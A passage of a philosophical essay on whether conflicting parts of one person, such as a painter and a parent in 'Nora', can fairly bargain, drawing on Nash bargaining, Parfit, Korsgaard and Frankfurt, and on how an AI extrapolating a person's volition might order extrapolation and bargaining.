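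The original argument is about groups of people, but its arithmetic also applies to one person with a self-punishing part. Suppose that part has a weight of 1 per cent, and the rest of the person values a good life at 1, an empty life at 0 and a life of misery at −100. At the random dictator point, the rest has a 99 per cent chance of a good life and a 1 per cent chance of misery, which is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. It would therefore accept an empty life rather than let the bargaining fail, giving up everything it values to avoid a 1 per cent chance of misery.

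A bargain may take less from the rest than the rest would concede if it had to. If the self-punishing part wants the exact reverse of what the rest wants, no outcome is better for both than the random dictator point, so bargaining leaves the rest with −0.01. But suppose the self-punishing part gets 1 from misery, 0 from a good life and 0.5 from an empty one. Both sides can then gain by agreeing, and the weighted Nash solution leaves the rest with 0.97. If misery were ten times as bad for the rest, at −1,000, the rest would keep only 0.88, even though the other part's weight would still be 1 per cent. If the Nash solution ignored the weights, the rest would keep about half the value of a good life even with misery at −100.

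Yudkowsky has good reason to reject the random dictator point, but the other disagreement points would not protect the person either. If the disagreement point is each part's worst outcome, the weighted Nash solution in the second case is an empty life, because giving up the whole of a good life reduces the other parts' gain, measured from −100, by only 1 per cent. Counting only outcomes on the Pareto frontier doesn't help, because misery is the self-punishing part's favourite outcome and is therefore on the frontier. If disagreement means an empty life, the self-punishing part already has its 0.5 and will refuse anything that makes the person's life better.

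The danger may be smaller inside one person than in Cederborg's case, where a powerful AI could invent punishments for billions of people that go far beyond anything a person could do to himself. If a person's self-hatred has a weight of 1 per cent, the rest of him prefers an empty life to disagreement only if misery is more than 99 times as bad as a good life is good. At a weight of 10 per cent, the threshold falls to 9 times. A reader who reviewed Cederborg's post pointed out that the problem could also arise with small stakes, for example among five people and two goods, cake and spanking, if one of the five is a sadist.

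### Excluding spite

Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless it shows concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI considering it. The AI would then ignore the fanatics' wish to punish other people, and nobody would need to make concessions to them to prevent the punishment. Soileau's restriction is too weak for this purpose because it stops a dictator from causing harm that the dictator is indifferent to, whereas the fanatics want the harm.

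The remedy works only if we can tell whom a preference is about. This is fairly easy with separate people, but all of Nora's parts have preferences about how the same woman should live. We could treat each part as one of Cederborg's individuals, so that one part's wish to make the others miserable would need their approval. That would exclude the self-punishing part's main demand.

The rule might also exclude demands that we want to keep. The smoker's health-conscious self wants no smoking at any hour, including the hours when the other self is in command. The other self doesn't approve, so the demand counts only if it shows concern for that self's well-being, which it plausibly does. But a girl with anorexia might sincerely say that her fear of fat is a concern for her well-being too. To apply the rule, someone has to judge what is good for the person, and a bargain was attractive because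 nobody would have to. The person could make that judgement by deciding on reflection which desires to admit, but the bargain would then apply only to those desires.

### A guaranteed minimum

Another approach guarantees each part a minimum that it keeps if the talks fail, like the share of a person's resources that Kaczmarek and colleagues give to each moral theory. If Nora's ideals have equal weight, each gets ten hours a week, which gives the painter 0.5 and the parent 0.71. That outcome is already on the Pareto frontier, so there is nothing left to bargain over, and Nora spends half her time painting whichever bargaining rule she prefers.

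This is a clear and stable starting point, and neither part can improve its share by causing trouble. But the outcome now depends on the shares, so the method assumes that we already know what each part is entitled to. It also assumes that the parts can use their shares separately without much loss, which would be false if Nora could achieve much less than half of each ideal in half her time. Separate shares can also make a person's behaviour more extreme, as they do for Hot and Cold in Liu and colleagues' model.

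Giving the self-punishing part ownership of some of the person's time is the wrong kind of protection, because even one per cent of waking time is about an hour a week, which is long enough to do lasting damage. A guaranteed minimum level of welfare would be safer. We could stipulate, for example, that the welfare of the rest of the person never falls below 0, whatever happens in the bargaining. But a minimum for every part would include the self-punishing one, and when its wishes are the exact reverse of the other parts' wishes, any satisfaction guaranteed to it makes the other parts worse off. Giving it no minimum would treat its claim as weaker than theirs, and nothing in the method justifies that.

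### Leaving out threats

In later work on bargaining, Nash let the parties choose what they would do if the talks failed, knowing that the choice would affect the settlement. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example of what this can lead to. Two parties who pursue their own interests get 3 each, and the Nash solution from there gives them 4 each. But one party can also take an action that leaves it with 2 and the other with −3. If that is the disagreement point, the party making the threat gets 4.75 and the other gets 2.5, which is less than it would have had if nobody had bargained at all. (The 5.5 and 2.75 that the paper gives for this solution are the gains over the disagreement point.)

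The paper expresses doubt that such threats should count. People often can't commit to carrying out a threat that would also hurt them, and it seems reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor proposes "kinder fallback points" that would make a settlement less dependent on threats, and describes the question as open.

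For Nora, leaving out threats would mean asking what each part would do if it weren't trying to influence the bargain. If the parent spoils her days in the studio with guilt only to win more time, that guilt would no longer count, but it would still count if she feels guilty because her son is unhappy. The two kinds of guilt may look the same to other people, and perhaps to Nora herself.

Excluding threats from the disagreement point is also circular. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* points out that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on an assumed default outcome. A part makes a threat when it proposes to leave another part worse off than the default would, so we need a disagreement point before we can recognise the threats we want to exclude from it. The parent's demand for more evenings is extortion if the default is that Nora paints, but it is fair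 trade if the default is that she is at home, because the parent would then be giving up its time.

Even a perfect test for threats would not stop the self-punishing part, because that part isn't making a threat. A threat is something a party would prefer not to carry out, and this part would choose misery even if there were nobody to bargain with. Yudkowsky's note applies to such cases, since the trolls want the harm for its own sake. Refusing the self-punishing part requires an objection to what it wants, which no choice of disagreement point can provide.

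## Whether parts of a person can be owed fairness

Denying a self-punishing part any say could wrong it only if it is possible to wrong a part of a person. The case for a fair bargain has three premises: a divided person contains parties with distinct interests, distinct interests give rise to claims, and people ought to settle conflicting claims fairly. If all three are true, Nora owes the painter and the parent in her a fair division of her free time, much as two sisters owe each other a fair division of an inheritance.

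### How many parts?

A person's parts are harder to count than two sisters are. Suppose Leo wants to write. We could say he has a single wish to write, or one wish for fame and another for craft. Writing only thrillers gets him 1 for fame and 0.1 for craft, while writing only literary novels gets him 0.3 for fame and 1 for craft. A mixture gets him amounts in between. He cares four times as much about fame as about craft.

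If Leo has a single wish to write, it already includes this trade-off, and he should write nothing but thrillers. If fame and craft are separate parts with 80 and 20 per cent of the weight, the weighted Nash solution, measured from zero, gives thrillers about 80 per cent of his writing time. With equal weights, it gives them 34 per cent. Dividing the weight solved the problem for identical copies of a moral theory, but it doesn't solve it here, because fame and craft aren't copies. Treating them as two parts reopens a trade-off Leo had already made, and this changes his answer even if the weights match how much he cares about each.

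If we counted two parts wherever two wishes can conflict, the number of parts in Leo would depend on the book trade, because his wishes would never conflict if literary novels brought as much fame as thrillers. Jamison and Wegener go much further and hold that any two decisions come from different selves, since something in the person has changed in between. If every such self had an equal claim to fairness, a man who checked his phone a hundred times in an afternoon would have far more claimants than a man who sat and read.

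*The Resolution Game* (Migrow and Uhl, 2011) recognises motives that arise systematically in certain situations. This criterion sensibly leaves out passing whims, but it would include a compulsion, and it can't be used to determine whether Leo has one wish or two.

Someone who only wants to predict Leo's behaviour can divide him into two parts for one purpose and five for another, but the number of claims to fairness can't vary in this way. For example, a sister isn't owed a second share of an inheritance just because a model that splits her in two makes better predictions.

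### Little people inside the person

The homunculus objection, named after the Latin for "little man", is that explaining a person's choices by smaller persons inside them only repeats the problem. If Nora hesitates because the painter and the parent in her disagree, we still have to explain how the painter decides. The painter might hesitate too, between portraits and landscapes, and then it would seem to need parts of its own.

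The usual reply is that parts can be simpler than the whole. Shefrin and Thaler's doers only want to spend more, so there is no need to look for further doers inside them. The model doesn't need a little person in charge either. In *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, Ainslie describes the ego as emerging from an internal marketplace, much as Adam Smith saw order emerging from trade. Elsewhere he says that his bargains between successive selves require neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals.

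This is a good defence of the models as explanations, but it makes the moral argument harder. A doer that only wants to spend has no view of its life as a whole, and it is hard to see how anyone could treat it unjustly. To give the painter a more serious claim, we would have to credit it with memories, plans and an idea of a good life. Those memories and plans are Nora's, so as the painter became more like someone she could owe something, it would also become less distinct from her.

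### Evidence from the brain

Jamison and Wegener's evidence that present and future selves are separate comes mainly from brain scans. The temporal poles, the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction become more active when people think about what others believe or intend. Jamison and Wegener cite five studies in which people imagined themselves in the future, and report that much the same areas were active.

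Jamison and Wegener also describe an experiment by Wegener and colleagues in which volunteers chose between money now and money after a week, a month or a year. Activity around the temporoparietal junction declined as the delay grew, especially in people who discounted the future more. Jamison and Wegener infer that people find it harder to predict or empathise with a distant future self, as they do with a distant acquaintance.

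The correlation was strong, at 0.74, but with only 16 volunteers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Jamison and Wegener acknowledge that the temporoparietal junction has other functions, and that overlapping activity doesn't prove that a single system is at work. They also acknowledge that choices that look alike could come from entirely separate processes. For example, a person might give up $2 so that a stranger gets $4, and might also give up $2 now to get $4 later.

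Bulley et al. (2022), in *Intertemporal choice reflects value comparison rather than self-control*, offer a different account of such choices. Their participants were more confident in decisions that matched their separate valuations of the rewards, and more often changed decisions they were less confident in. Bulley et al. conclude that people are comparing values they are unsure of, as they do in choices that don't involve self-control. If so, someone who wavers between money now and money later may just be unsure how much the later money is worth to him.

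Jamison and Wegener suggest that since society stops people from seriously harming their neighbours, it might also protect future selves, for example by subsidising saving or requiring a waiting period before marriage. But they say society would first have to decide explicitly that future selves have rights comparable to those of present people. The scans show only how people think about their future selves, and Jamison and Wegener are right not to treat them as a substitute for that decision. They also set aside models in which several selves compete at the same moment, so their evidence has little bearing on Nora's painter and parent.

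### Losses and gains in one life

Distinct interests more clearly give rise to claims when they belong to different people. A man who has a tooth drilled today to prevent toothache next month both bears the pain and gets the benefit. If a dentist could prevent the man's toothache by drilling a neighbour's healthy tooth instead, the neighbour would suffer without compensation, however much pain the procedure prevented overall.

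Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, objects that utilitarianism overlooks the difference between one person and many. Under utilitarianism, the total satisfaction in a society matters directly and who gets it matters only indirectly, as a person might care only indirectly about which years of his life are the happy ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* notes that many people accept maximising the good within a single life but think it wrong to do so across several lives, because that ignores the separateness of persons.

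If Nora gives up a Saturday in the studio for her son's birthday, the loss and the gain are both hers. In one sense the painter in her gets nothing in return, as a defender of the parts will say, because a birthday party can't replace a picture, and Nora may always regret not painting it. But people regret many losses that were nobody's fault and unfair to nobody. Someone who can afford only one of two holidays may regret missing the other without having wronged the part of himself that wanted it.

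To test whether the parts have claims of their own, we need a case in which being fair to them would make the person's life worse. Suppose one plan gives two sisters benefits of 9 and 2, and another gives them 5 each. The first plan has the larger total, but the sister who gets 2 has a good reason to object. Now suppose Nora could compare her two parts' satisfactions and knew that a year with 9 for the painter and 2 for the parent would be better for her, all things considered, than a year with 5 for each. What reason would she still have to choose the even year?

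She might say that a balanced life is better, but then the uneven year wasn't better for her after all. She might say that her children would suffer. That is an excellent reason, but the claim is theirs. If the parent in her had its own claim, she would have a further reason, and it is hard to say what that could be.

Rawls thinks that principles of justice come from a fair agreement or bargain between moral persons, meaning rational beings who have their own ends and are capable of a sense of justice. The painter in Nora has an end, and perhaps is only an end. It has no sense of justice that would let it accept less than it could get because the parent deserves more. Nora herself does have a sense of justice, but she could use it for either part.

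Migrow and Uhl nevertheless apply part of this approach to a single person. In their model, a planning self makes a resolution, such as having no more than three drinks, and an enjoying self later decides whether to keep it. They imagine an impartial self that has an equal chance of being either one, and so gives both equal weight. By this standard, people break their resolutions too often, but they also rely too often on outside restraints, such as giving someone else their car keys.

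Migrow and Uhl reasonably complain that economists give too much weight to the planner, since the enjoying self may know better how good the party is. But it is odd to describe someone as having an equal chance of being either self when they will certainly be both in turn. And we can accept the point about the party without giving the enjoying self any standing. The pleasure counts because the same person who made the resolution will enjoy the party.

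### Later selves and parts that exist together

The philosopher Derek Parfit denied that any deep fact makes a life the life of one person. He thought a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of connected mental events. These connections vary in strength. A woman of seventy may remember little of what she did at twenty and share few of the aims she had then. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) suggests that accepting this view may weaken some moral principles and extend others to new cases.

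Those two effects have opposite implications for the separateness of persons. If the boundary between two people is shallower than we thought, there may be less objection to balancing one person's loss against another's gain. But if a later self is somewhat like another person, we can no longer assume that a gain later in life makes up for an earlier loss. *Comments* (Parfit 1986) treats compensation between different moments of one life as no less problematic than compensation between people. On this view, a girl who starts smoking at fifteen may be imposing lung cancer on someone only loosely connected to her.

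That is plausible in the girl's case, but it has some odd implications elsewhere. If the stages of a life were the real claimants, a woman's miserable youth would give us no special reason to make her middle age easier, because the benefit would go to someone else.

Fairness between stages may also be the wrong aim. In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He also expects to become more conservative, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. A fair bargain between the young man and the old one would presumably let the old man keep some of the estate. But if the young man is right about what the peasants deserve, they don't deserve less because he will change his mind, and a bargain would settle the matter by his claims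 rather than theirs.

Parfit's argument for treating later selves as separate relies on weak connections over time, but the painter and the parent are about as closely connected as they could be. They have the same memories, and Nora can worry about her son while she mixes her paints. Patients whose surgeons have cut the main nerves between the two halves of the brain come closest to having separate parts at a single time. In some experiments, each half seems unaware of what the other is doing. Parfit (1987) took such cases to show that the mind is unified at a given moment because its experiences are conscious together. By that standard, Nora's two ideals belong to one mind.

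Parfit gives Nora at thirty-five some reason to consider what she owes to Nora at seventy. The older Nora might want both a body of work to look back on and children who still visit, so she doesn't represent either part.

### Combat and constitution

The remaining premise is that people should settle conflicting claims fairly. Christine Korsgaard, another philosopher, would question whether a person's desires conflict in this way. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) accepts that no deep fact unites a person, even at a single moment, and argues that people are unified because they have to act and have only one body to act with. If the two halves of someone's brain sent opposite orders to the limbs, neither would achieve anything. Like the parties to Rawls's agreement, they must reach a unanimous decision, but they need one because they share a body, regardless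 of what either half might deserve.

Korsgaard also describes how choosing feels to the person doing it. Even if the strongest desire always wins, a person who is deliberating looks for reasons to act on one desire rather than the other, instead of just waiting to find out which is stronger. She therefore relies on some principle she regards as her own.

*Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard 2008) develops the contrast into two models of the mind. In the Combat Model, which Korsgaard associates with Hume, reason and passion struggle for control. In the Constitutional Model, which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs. *Kant and the Constitutional Model* explains that an inclination proposes an action and reason decides whether to accept it. The person identifies with the whole arrangement rather than with her reason, and the arrangement gives reason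 the job of deciding for the good of the whole. It would be despotism for any part, even reason, merely to overpower the others.

Neither model makes it likely that a person owes fairness to her parts. In the Combat Model, the parts have power, but there is nobody above them who could owe them anything. In the Constitutional Model, there is someone who decides, but the desires come to her as proposals. If Nora feels like painting tonight and decides against it, she may have been foolish to turn down the proposal, but she hasn't been unjust to it. Her desire is more like a finance ministry that loses an argument about the budget than a citizen who loses her home to a new road.

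### Could a bargain be the constitution?

Nora could still adopt a bargain as her way of making decisions. Garnett (2011), in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, argues that any principle of choice can give a person the basic unity that Korsgaard requires. One of Korsgaard's examples is Jeremy, a student who sits down to revise for an exam. He feels restless, goes for a walk and sees an interesting book in a shop. Before he can get to it, he meets a friend and goes with him to a bar. The noise gives him a headache, so he leaves before his beer arrives and is in too much pain to study.

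Korsgaard thinks Jeremy is disunified because each impulse undoes the last. Garnett replies that Jeremy consistently follows the principle of acting on whatever desire is strongest at the time. A person with better principles could have the same evening if the book were a rare present for his father and the friend were someone he hoped to marry.

If Jeremy's principle gives him a constitution, so would a rule to follow the Nash solution, and that constitution would probably be more useful. Bargaining over the whole evening, his parts might agree to take a short walk, then revise, and leave the beer until after the exam. The bargain keeps the parts distinct, but this is not an objection to it because, as Garnett points out, republics deliberately separate the powers of government without becoming defective states.

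Korsgaard wants more than this basic unity, and whether a bargain provides it depends on how Nora sets up the bargain. Korsgaard allows a person to treat the strength of a desire as a reason for acting on it, if she does so on a principle of her own. If Nora uses her present conflict as the disagreement point, the stronger part gets more because it is stronger, as in Henkel's contest, and the bargain is close to combat. If she chooses the weights on reflection and uses a disagreement point that neither part can shift in its favor by causing trouble, she has a better claim to be deciding for herself.

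Nora's parts can't choose the bargaining rule for her. Korsgaard, following Kant, imagines a hundred people who want to form a state. Ninety-eight want majority rule and two want a man named Solomon to govern. The ninety-eight can't legitimately settle the question by outvoting the two, because whether the majority should rule is what they disagree about. Nora's parts would have the same problem, since on her original numbers the painter does best under the utilitarian rule and the parent under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If they bargained over which to use, they would need another rule for that bargain. Nora has to choose, and her authority to do so can't come from the bargain.

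Nora might also settle a conflict without any rule. Garnett borrows a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption, but can't sign the papers when the time comes. She still believes the reasons favor adoption, but she sides with her wish to keep the child, and the decision is deeply her own. If Nora found that she could not give up painting, or could not miss another bedtime, she might learn more about herself from that than from the Nash solution.

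### Agents as coalitions

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed understanding agents as coalitions of parts with their own goals. Korsgaard has a related view of groups. She thinks that agents come in different sizes, and that a group that needs to act as a unit must make itself into a sort of person, such as a corporation. But she starts from the need for a single agent. Bargaining fits more naturally into a coalitional account, which starts from the parts.

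It also suggests a practical reason to treat the parts well, since a coalition may work badly if some members get too little. The painter in Nora can't leave, but if Nora neglects that part of herself for years, she may become resentful or unable to concentrate on anything else, so it is sensible for her to keep some time for painting.

However, the reason is strongest for parts that cause trouble. Suppose Nora also has a faint wish to learn the cello, which she has ignored since she was twelve and which has never bothered her. A coalition that divided its time only to prevent conflict would give the cello none. A coalition of people would owe something even to a member who never complained, because that member is a person with a life of her own. To show that Nora owes her wish to play the cello anything, we would need a similar fact about that wish, and a theory of how agents stay unified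 doesn't provide one.

### A procedure the person adopts

If Nora's parts have no standing of their own, she may still have good reasons to let them bargain. People divide their wages between envelopes marked "rent" and "food" to avoid spending the rent money on dinner, and they can do this without thinking that either category is owed a fair share. Nora has two ideals that she can't measure on one scale, and she tends to neglect whichever she is thinking about less that day. A weighted Nash solution would reserve time for both.

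The bargain would then need a different defence. Nora would adopt it because it helps her live in a way she endorses, and she could drop it if it stopped helping. Leo could count fame and craft as one wish or two, whichever helped him think more clearly about his work. Someone with a self-punishing part could give that part no say because its aims are bad for him.

She would also lose the binding force of a promise. If the painter were a separate party, Nora's agreement to keep Saturdays for the studio would be a promise to someone else, and only the painter could release her. If the agreement is her own procedure, it is only a vow in Schelling's sense, and she can release herself on any Friday night when she feels guilty about the children. To keep her Saturdays, she may have to pay for the studio in advance or arrange to meet another painter there.

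## Using a bargain to extrapolate what a person would want

Nora might adopt a bargain this year and regret it next year, so her adopting it doesn't show that she would want it on reflection. An AI trying to serve her could check whether a better-informed Nora would still choose the bargain, or it could use a bargain between her parts to work out what a better-informed Nora would choose. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for an AI that serves people's extrapolated volition discusses a man with a desire he would rather not have, but it doesn't suggest bargaining inside one person.

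### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him, but a look inside his mind shows that he simply hates Steve and has made up the public-spirited reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow into a being of pure energy who hates nobody. With better information, he would stop believing in such beings, but his wish to stop hating would remain and grow stronger. If the hatred faded, he would look back on his plan with horror. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

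He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation, meaning that Fred would need a lot of education and argument before he found the conclusion obvious. Telling Fred which box holds the diamond is a much shorter step. But Yudkowsky suspects that if people could routinely alter their own minds, we would think of Fred's later regret about Steve much as we think of his regret about choosing the wrong box.

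The AI would have to ask whether Fred wants a desire to count before asking what he wants done. Fred would presumably say that his hatred shouldn't count. The example concerns only whether killing Steve would help Fred, although Steve has stronger grounds than Fred to object, and Yudkowsky says he would refuse to help with a murder in any case.

Yudkowsky also gives two rules for humankind that we could try on one person. Where people's future wishes are unpredictable, the AI should leave their options open. It should also need more evidence to steer people towards something than to stop them from doing something. If our distant descendants will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Later in the essay, he drops the second rule from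 the starting design because he doesn't want to build in a need for compromise, and leaves it as something people might choose to live under.

Neither rule is neutral for Nora. An AI could save money for a painting course while she decided, but it couldn't stop her children from growing up. A rule that makes change easy to block in effect makes her present conflict the disagreement point, so if she hardly paints now, it favors the parent in her.

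Arbital's later account of the proposal gives the extrapolated person more self-control, and notes that this raises the question of which parts of the self should control which. More self-control would help Fred keep his temper, but it might also help a girl with anorexia eat even less. An AI would therefore have to know which part of a person would use the extra self-control before adding it to its model of them.

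### A bargain with hatred

Suppose the AI lets Fred's parts bargain without asking him which desires should count. The part that hates Steve has a weight of 0.2, and the rest of Fred has 0.8. The options are killing Steve and leaving him alone. Each side rates its favourite at 1 and the other option at 0, and disagreement gives each side 0. As with two rival moral theories, the weighted Nash solution gives each side's favourite a chance equal to that side's weight, so Fred has a 20 per cent chance of killing Steve. That chance stays the same however much the rest of him abhors murder, because rescaling a side's ratings doesn't change the solution.

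Adding a milder option doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Fred could burn down Steve's hut, which the hating part rates at 0.7 and the rest of him at 0.9. The Nash solution is then to burn down the hut for certain. Leaving Steve alone would give the hating part nothing, making the whole product zero. From this disagreement point, any part with a positive weight gets something. The bargain guarantees that Fred leaves Steve alone only if the hatred has no weight, or if disagreement already means that he leaves Steve alone. Both conditions require someone to decide before the bargaining starts that the hatred should not get what it wants.

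That decision can't be part of the bargain, because the hating part would use its bargaining weight to keep its place. Yudkowsky makes a related point about the rules for a whole society, writing that people can hardly get rid of compromise if they have to compromise on how to do it.

Arbital describes a screen that doesn't depend on endorsement, as a fallback in case humanity's extrapolated wishes turn out to be monstrous. It would discard any part of a person's volition that, given unchecked power, would act without caring about anyone else. If we applied this to the parts of one person, it would remove Fred's hatred, since that part would act without regard for his other aims. But it would also remove both Nora's wish to be a wholly devoted painter and her wish to be a wholly present parent, because each would take all her time if unchecked. Endorsement is a better screen for her, because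 she can reject a grudge and still endorse both ideals, even though each would take all her time.

### Desires about desires

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in caring which of their desires move them to act. One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. If he takes the drug, he does so against his own will, because he had sided with his desire not to take it. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. Fred is like the unwilling addict, because he feels the hatred but has sided against it.

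The philosopher Peter Railton uses a similar idea when he defines what is good for a person as what the person would want himself to want if he were fully informed and made no mistakes in reasoning. Murphy (1999) notes that, of the theorists he quotes, only Railton relies on such second-order desires.

The philosopher Gary Watson soon objected to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is still a desire, and that being about another desire gives it no special authority. An example in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) illustrates the worry, though Shemmer uses it against Railton. John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. His wish reflects his own goals and is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. If the part of Fred that disapproves of hatred is just another party to the conflict, its wish to be rid of the hatred may be no better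 a guide to what is good for Fred than John's wish is to what is good for his neighbour.

People can even step back from their considered judgement. *Receptivity and the Will* (2009) describes how someone can treat the disposition to do what he ought as one more desire, distance himself from it and act against it. Frankfurt's example of the mother who can't sign the adoption papers is similar, except that most readers sympathise with her.

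The test that Yudkowsky applies to Fred doesn't remove the worry. If Fred's hatred faded, he would repudiate the killing. But if his conscience faded instead, he might repudiate his scruples and be glad to see Steve dead. Reducing either motive makes the other look right, so we need some reason to reduce his hatred rather than his conscience.

Fred's excuse shows a difference between his hatred and his conscience that goes beyond which desire disapproves of which. To kill Steve, he has to tell himself a false story, that he is protecting people. So even while planning the murder, he doesn't accept hatred as a reason, and better self-knowledge would take away the reason he does accept. The same objection doesn't apply to his conscience, because he doesn't need a false story to spare Steve.

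The argument works only for someone with Fred's kind of self-deception. A proud man who hated Steve openly would pass the test, and we would have to stop him for Steve's sake. The miser also passes, since he already knows what his money could buy. The girl with anorexia may fall between Fred and these two. If her fear rests partly on false beliefs about her body, information would weaken it, but she might still endorse what was left. The test is therefore better at ruling out desires that a person can't defend to himself than at showing that the ones he can defend should be trusted.

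### Three orders of work

An AI that used both extrapolation and bargaining would have to decide which to do first. Suppose Nora also resents a former friend and spends some of her free time writing anonymous attacks on the friend's exhibitions. She wishes she didn't. The painter and the parent each have a weight of 0.4, and the resentful part has 0.2. If the parts can't agree, each gets its worst outcome. For the painter and the resentful part, satisfaction is proportional to the hours they get. Nora thinks this is true of the parent as well, but if she understood her children better, she would see that the first hours with them count most. The parent's satisfaction is actually the square root of its share of her time, as in her original example.

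The three possible orders give her different weeks:

| Order | Attacks on the friend | Painting | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate each part, then bargain | 5 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| Bargain, then extrapolate | 4 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Extrapolate Nora, then bargain over what remains | 0 hours | 13.3 hours | 6.7 hours |

In the first order, the AI works out what each part would want if it knew more. The parent learns that the first few hours with the children do them the most good. The resentful part finds out which editors will print an unsigned review, but nothing it learns makes it want to stop, because that part, considered by itself, has no wish to be a better person. The Nash product is now g^0.2 × p^0.4 × (√c)^0.4, where g, p and c are the shares of time for the grudge, painting and the children. The last factor equals c^0.2, so the hours divide in the ratio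 1 to 2 to 1. Nora's better understanding of what her children need therefore gives the grudge five hours instead of four, and she spends the extra hour hurting someone else.

In the second order, the parts bargain first, using the beliefs they have now, and the grudge gets four hours while painting and the children get eight each. If that bargain is binding, extrapolation only teaches Nora how to use each part's hours better, so the reviews she writes in the grudge's hours get crueller. If an informed Nora can reopen the bargain, she drops the grudge and the remaining parts bargain again, so the first bargain has no effect.

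In the third order, the AI asks what Nora as a whole would want. She gives up the grudge and learns what her children need, but she still wants both to paint and to be with them. The painter and the parent then bargain over all 20 hours with equal weights, and painting gets two-thirds of the time, the same share the Nash rule gave it before.

The third order is the most reasonable because it corrects Nora's mistake about her children without benefiting a part she rejects. It also fits the order in which Yudkowsky would question Fred.

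However, the first step of the third order can go wrong. Suppose the parent in Nora wishes she cared less about painting. If such a wish were enough to exclude a desire, the AI would drop the painter along with the grudge, and nothing would remain to bargain over. Nora probably wouldn't share the wish while standing in her studio, whereas she feels ashamed of the reviews even while writing them. An AI would need to check for this kind of difference, and would sometimes get it wrong.

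Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no coherent answer for humankind. He would allow only a small search before the AI gave up, since he thinks an AI should never force an answer out of a method that doesn't work. Nora needs the same precaution, because a programmer who wanted her at home more could otherwise pick the second of the three orders and call the result her volition.

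### Is there one informed Nora?

The third order also assumes that extrapolation leads to one informed Nora, who might still have two ideals but would see both clearly. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes the appeal of such a "birds-eye point of view", from which we could survey all our possible lives and know what living each would be like. She and the philosopher David Sobel doubt that anyone could occupy it, and Sobel calls the approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*.

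In Shemmer's summary of their objection, a fully informed person must know how events feel to someone living each of the lives open to her. But experiencing an event from one point of view rules out experiencing it from a conflicting one. A call from the school is an interruption to a wholly devoted painter, while to a wholly devoted mother it is the most important thing that has happened all day. Nora can't feel both ways about the call while she compares the two lives, and if she feels neither, she is missing some of the information.

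Nora might try the lives one after another. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, distinguishes two versions of this. If she remembers each life, she may come to motherhood after a lifetime of painting, and she won't experience it as a woman who had never painted would. If she forgets each life before the next begins, she can judge each one honestly while living it, but her judgments may conflict, and she needs a way to combine them.

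Gwern replies that Sobel demands an adviser who never makes mistakes, though we don't ask that of any other method of judging lives, and people make rough comparisons all the time. Gwern cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who points out that nobody can compare flavours of ice cream perfectly either. One commenter suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend life A and others recommend life B, perhaps neither life is better, and a theory of well-being needn't rank them.

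That seems right about Nora, and it fits Yudkowsky's view that different possible future Freds, if they all learned enough to design an AI, would probably design different ones. But an AI that has to help Nora this week can't just report that her informed selves disagree.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes that an AI simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths, and put some of them in a parliament where they could vote and trade. In Nora's case, the bargaining would be between informed versions of her, each with a whole life in view, rather than between the painter and the parent who coexist in her.

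This proposal might also supply the weights that Nora couldn't find. If 60 per cent of the informed Noras sided with the painter and 40 per cent with the parent, the AI could use those figures, and the weighted Nash solution would have her paint for 15 hours a week. But the percentages depend on where the simulations begin. If the AI starts more of them on days when she has just sold a picture, the painter's weight rises. The percentages also measure how often reflection leads her to a conclusion, not how good her reasons for it are. She might end up a painter in most simulations because she reads a particular biography early on.

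### Why the actual person should listen

Even a single informed Nora might have no authority over the actual one. According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's article, Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Full information could change Nora so much that she would reasonably say that the informed woman isn't really her. Shemmer mentions a labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving theorems. The informed self's wish to tackle a hard problem is little evidence of what would be a good life for the labourer.

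In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to another of Rosati's objections, that the theory identifies a person with her current motives and so can't say what kind of person she should become. He would count her personal ideals among those motives. This answers Rosati when the ideals agree. Nora has two ideals that conflict, so an informed adviser who respected both would be as torn as she is.

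The philosopher David Enoch asks why we should improve the person at all. We change a battery so that the watch shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If Nora's good does depend on what she wants, it is harder to see why we should correct her wants first. For simple information, a good answer is that she wants it herself. Fred wants the diamond, so he wants his choice to depend on where it is. The same answer covers moral growth only as far as a person wants to grow, so it leads back to endorsement.

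Some people who discuss extrapolated volition think that bargaining should happen only between people, and that each person should resolve inner conflicts through reflection alone. On this view, the AI would point out an inconsistency to the informed person and ask how she wants to resolve it. Suppose someone likes the feeling of heat in his mouth and then learns that spicy food and hot food produce it in different ways. He might go on to value either, both or neither. He might even ask the AI to combine several of these answers in proportions he chose himself, in which case nobody would need a theory of what his parts deserve.

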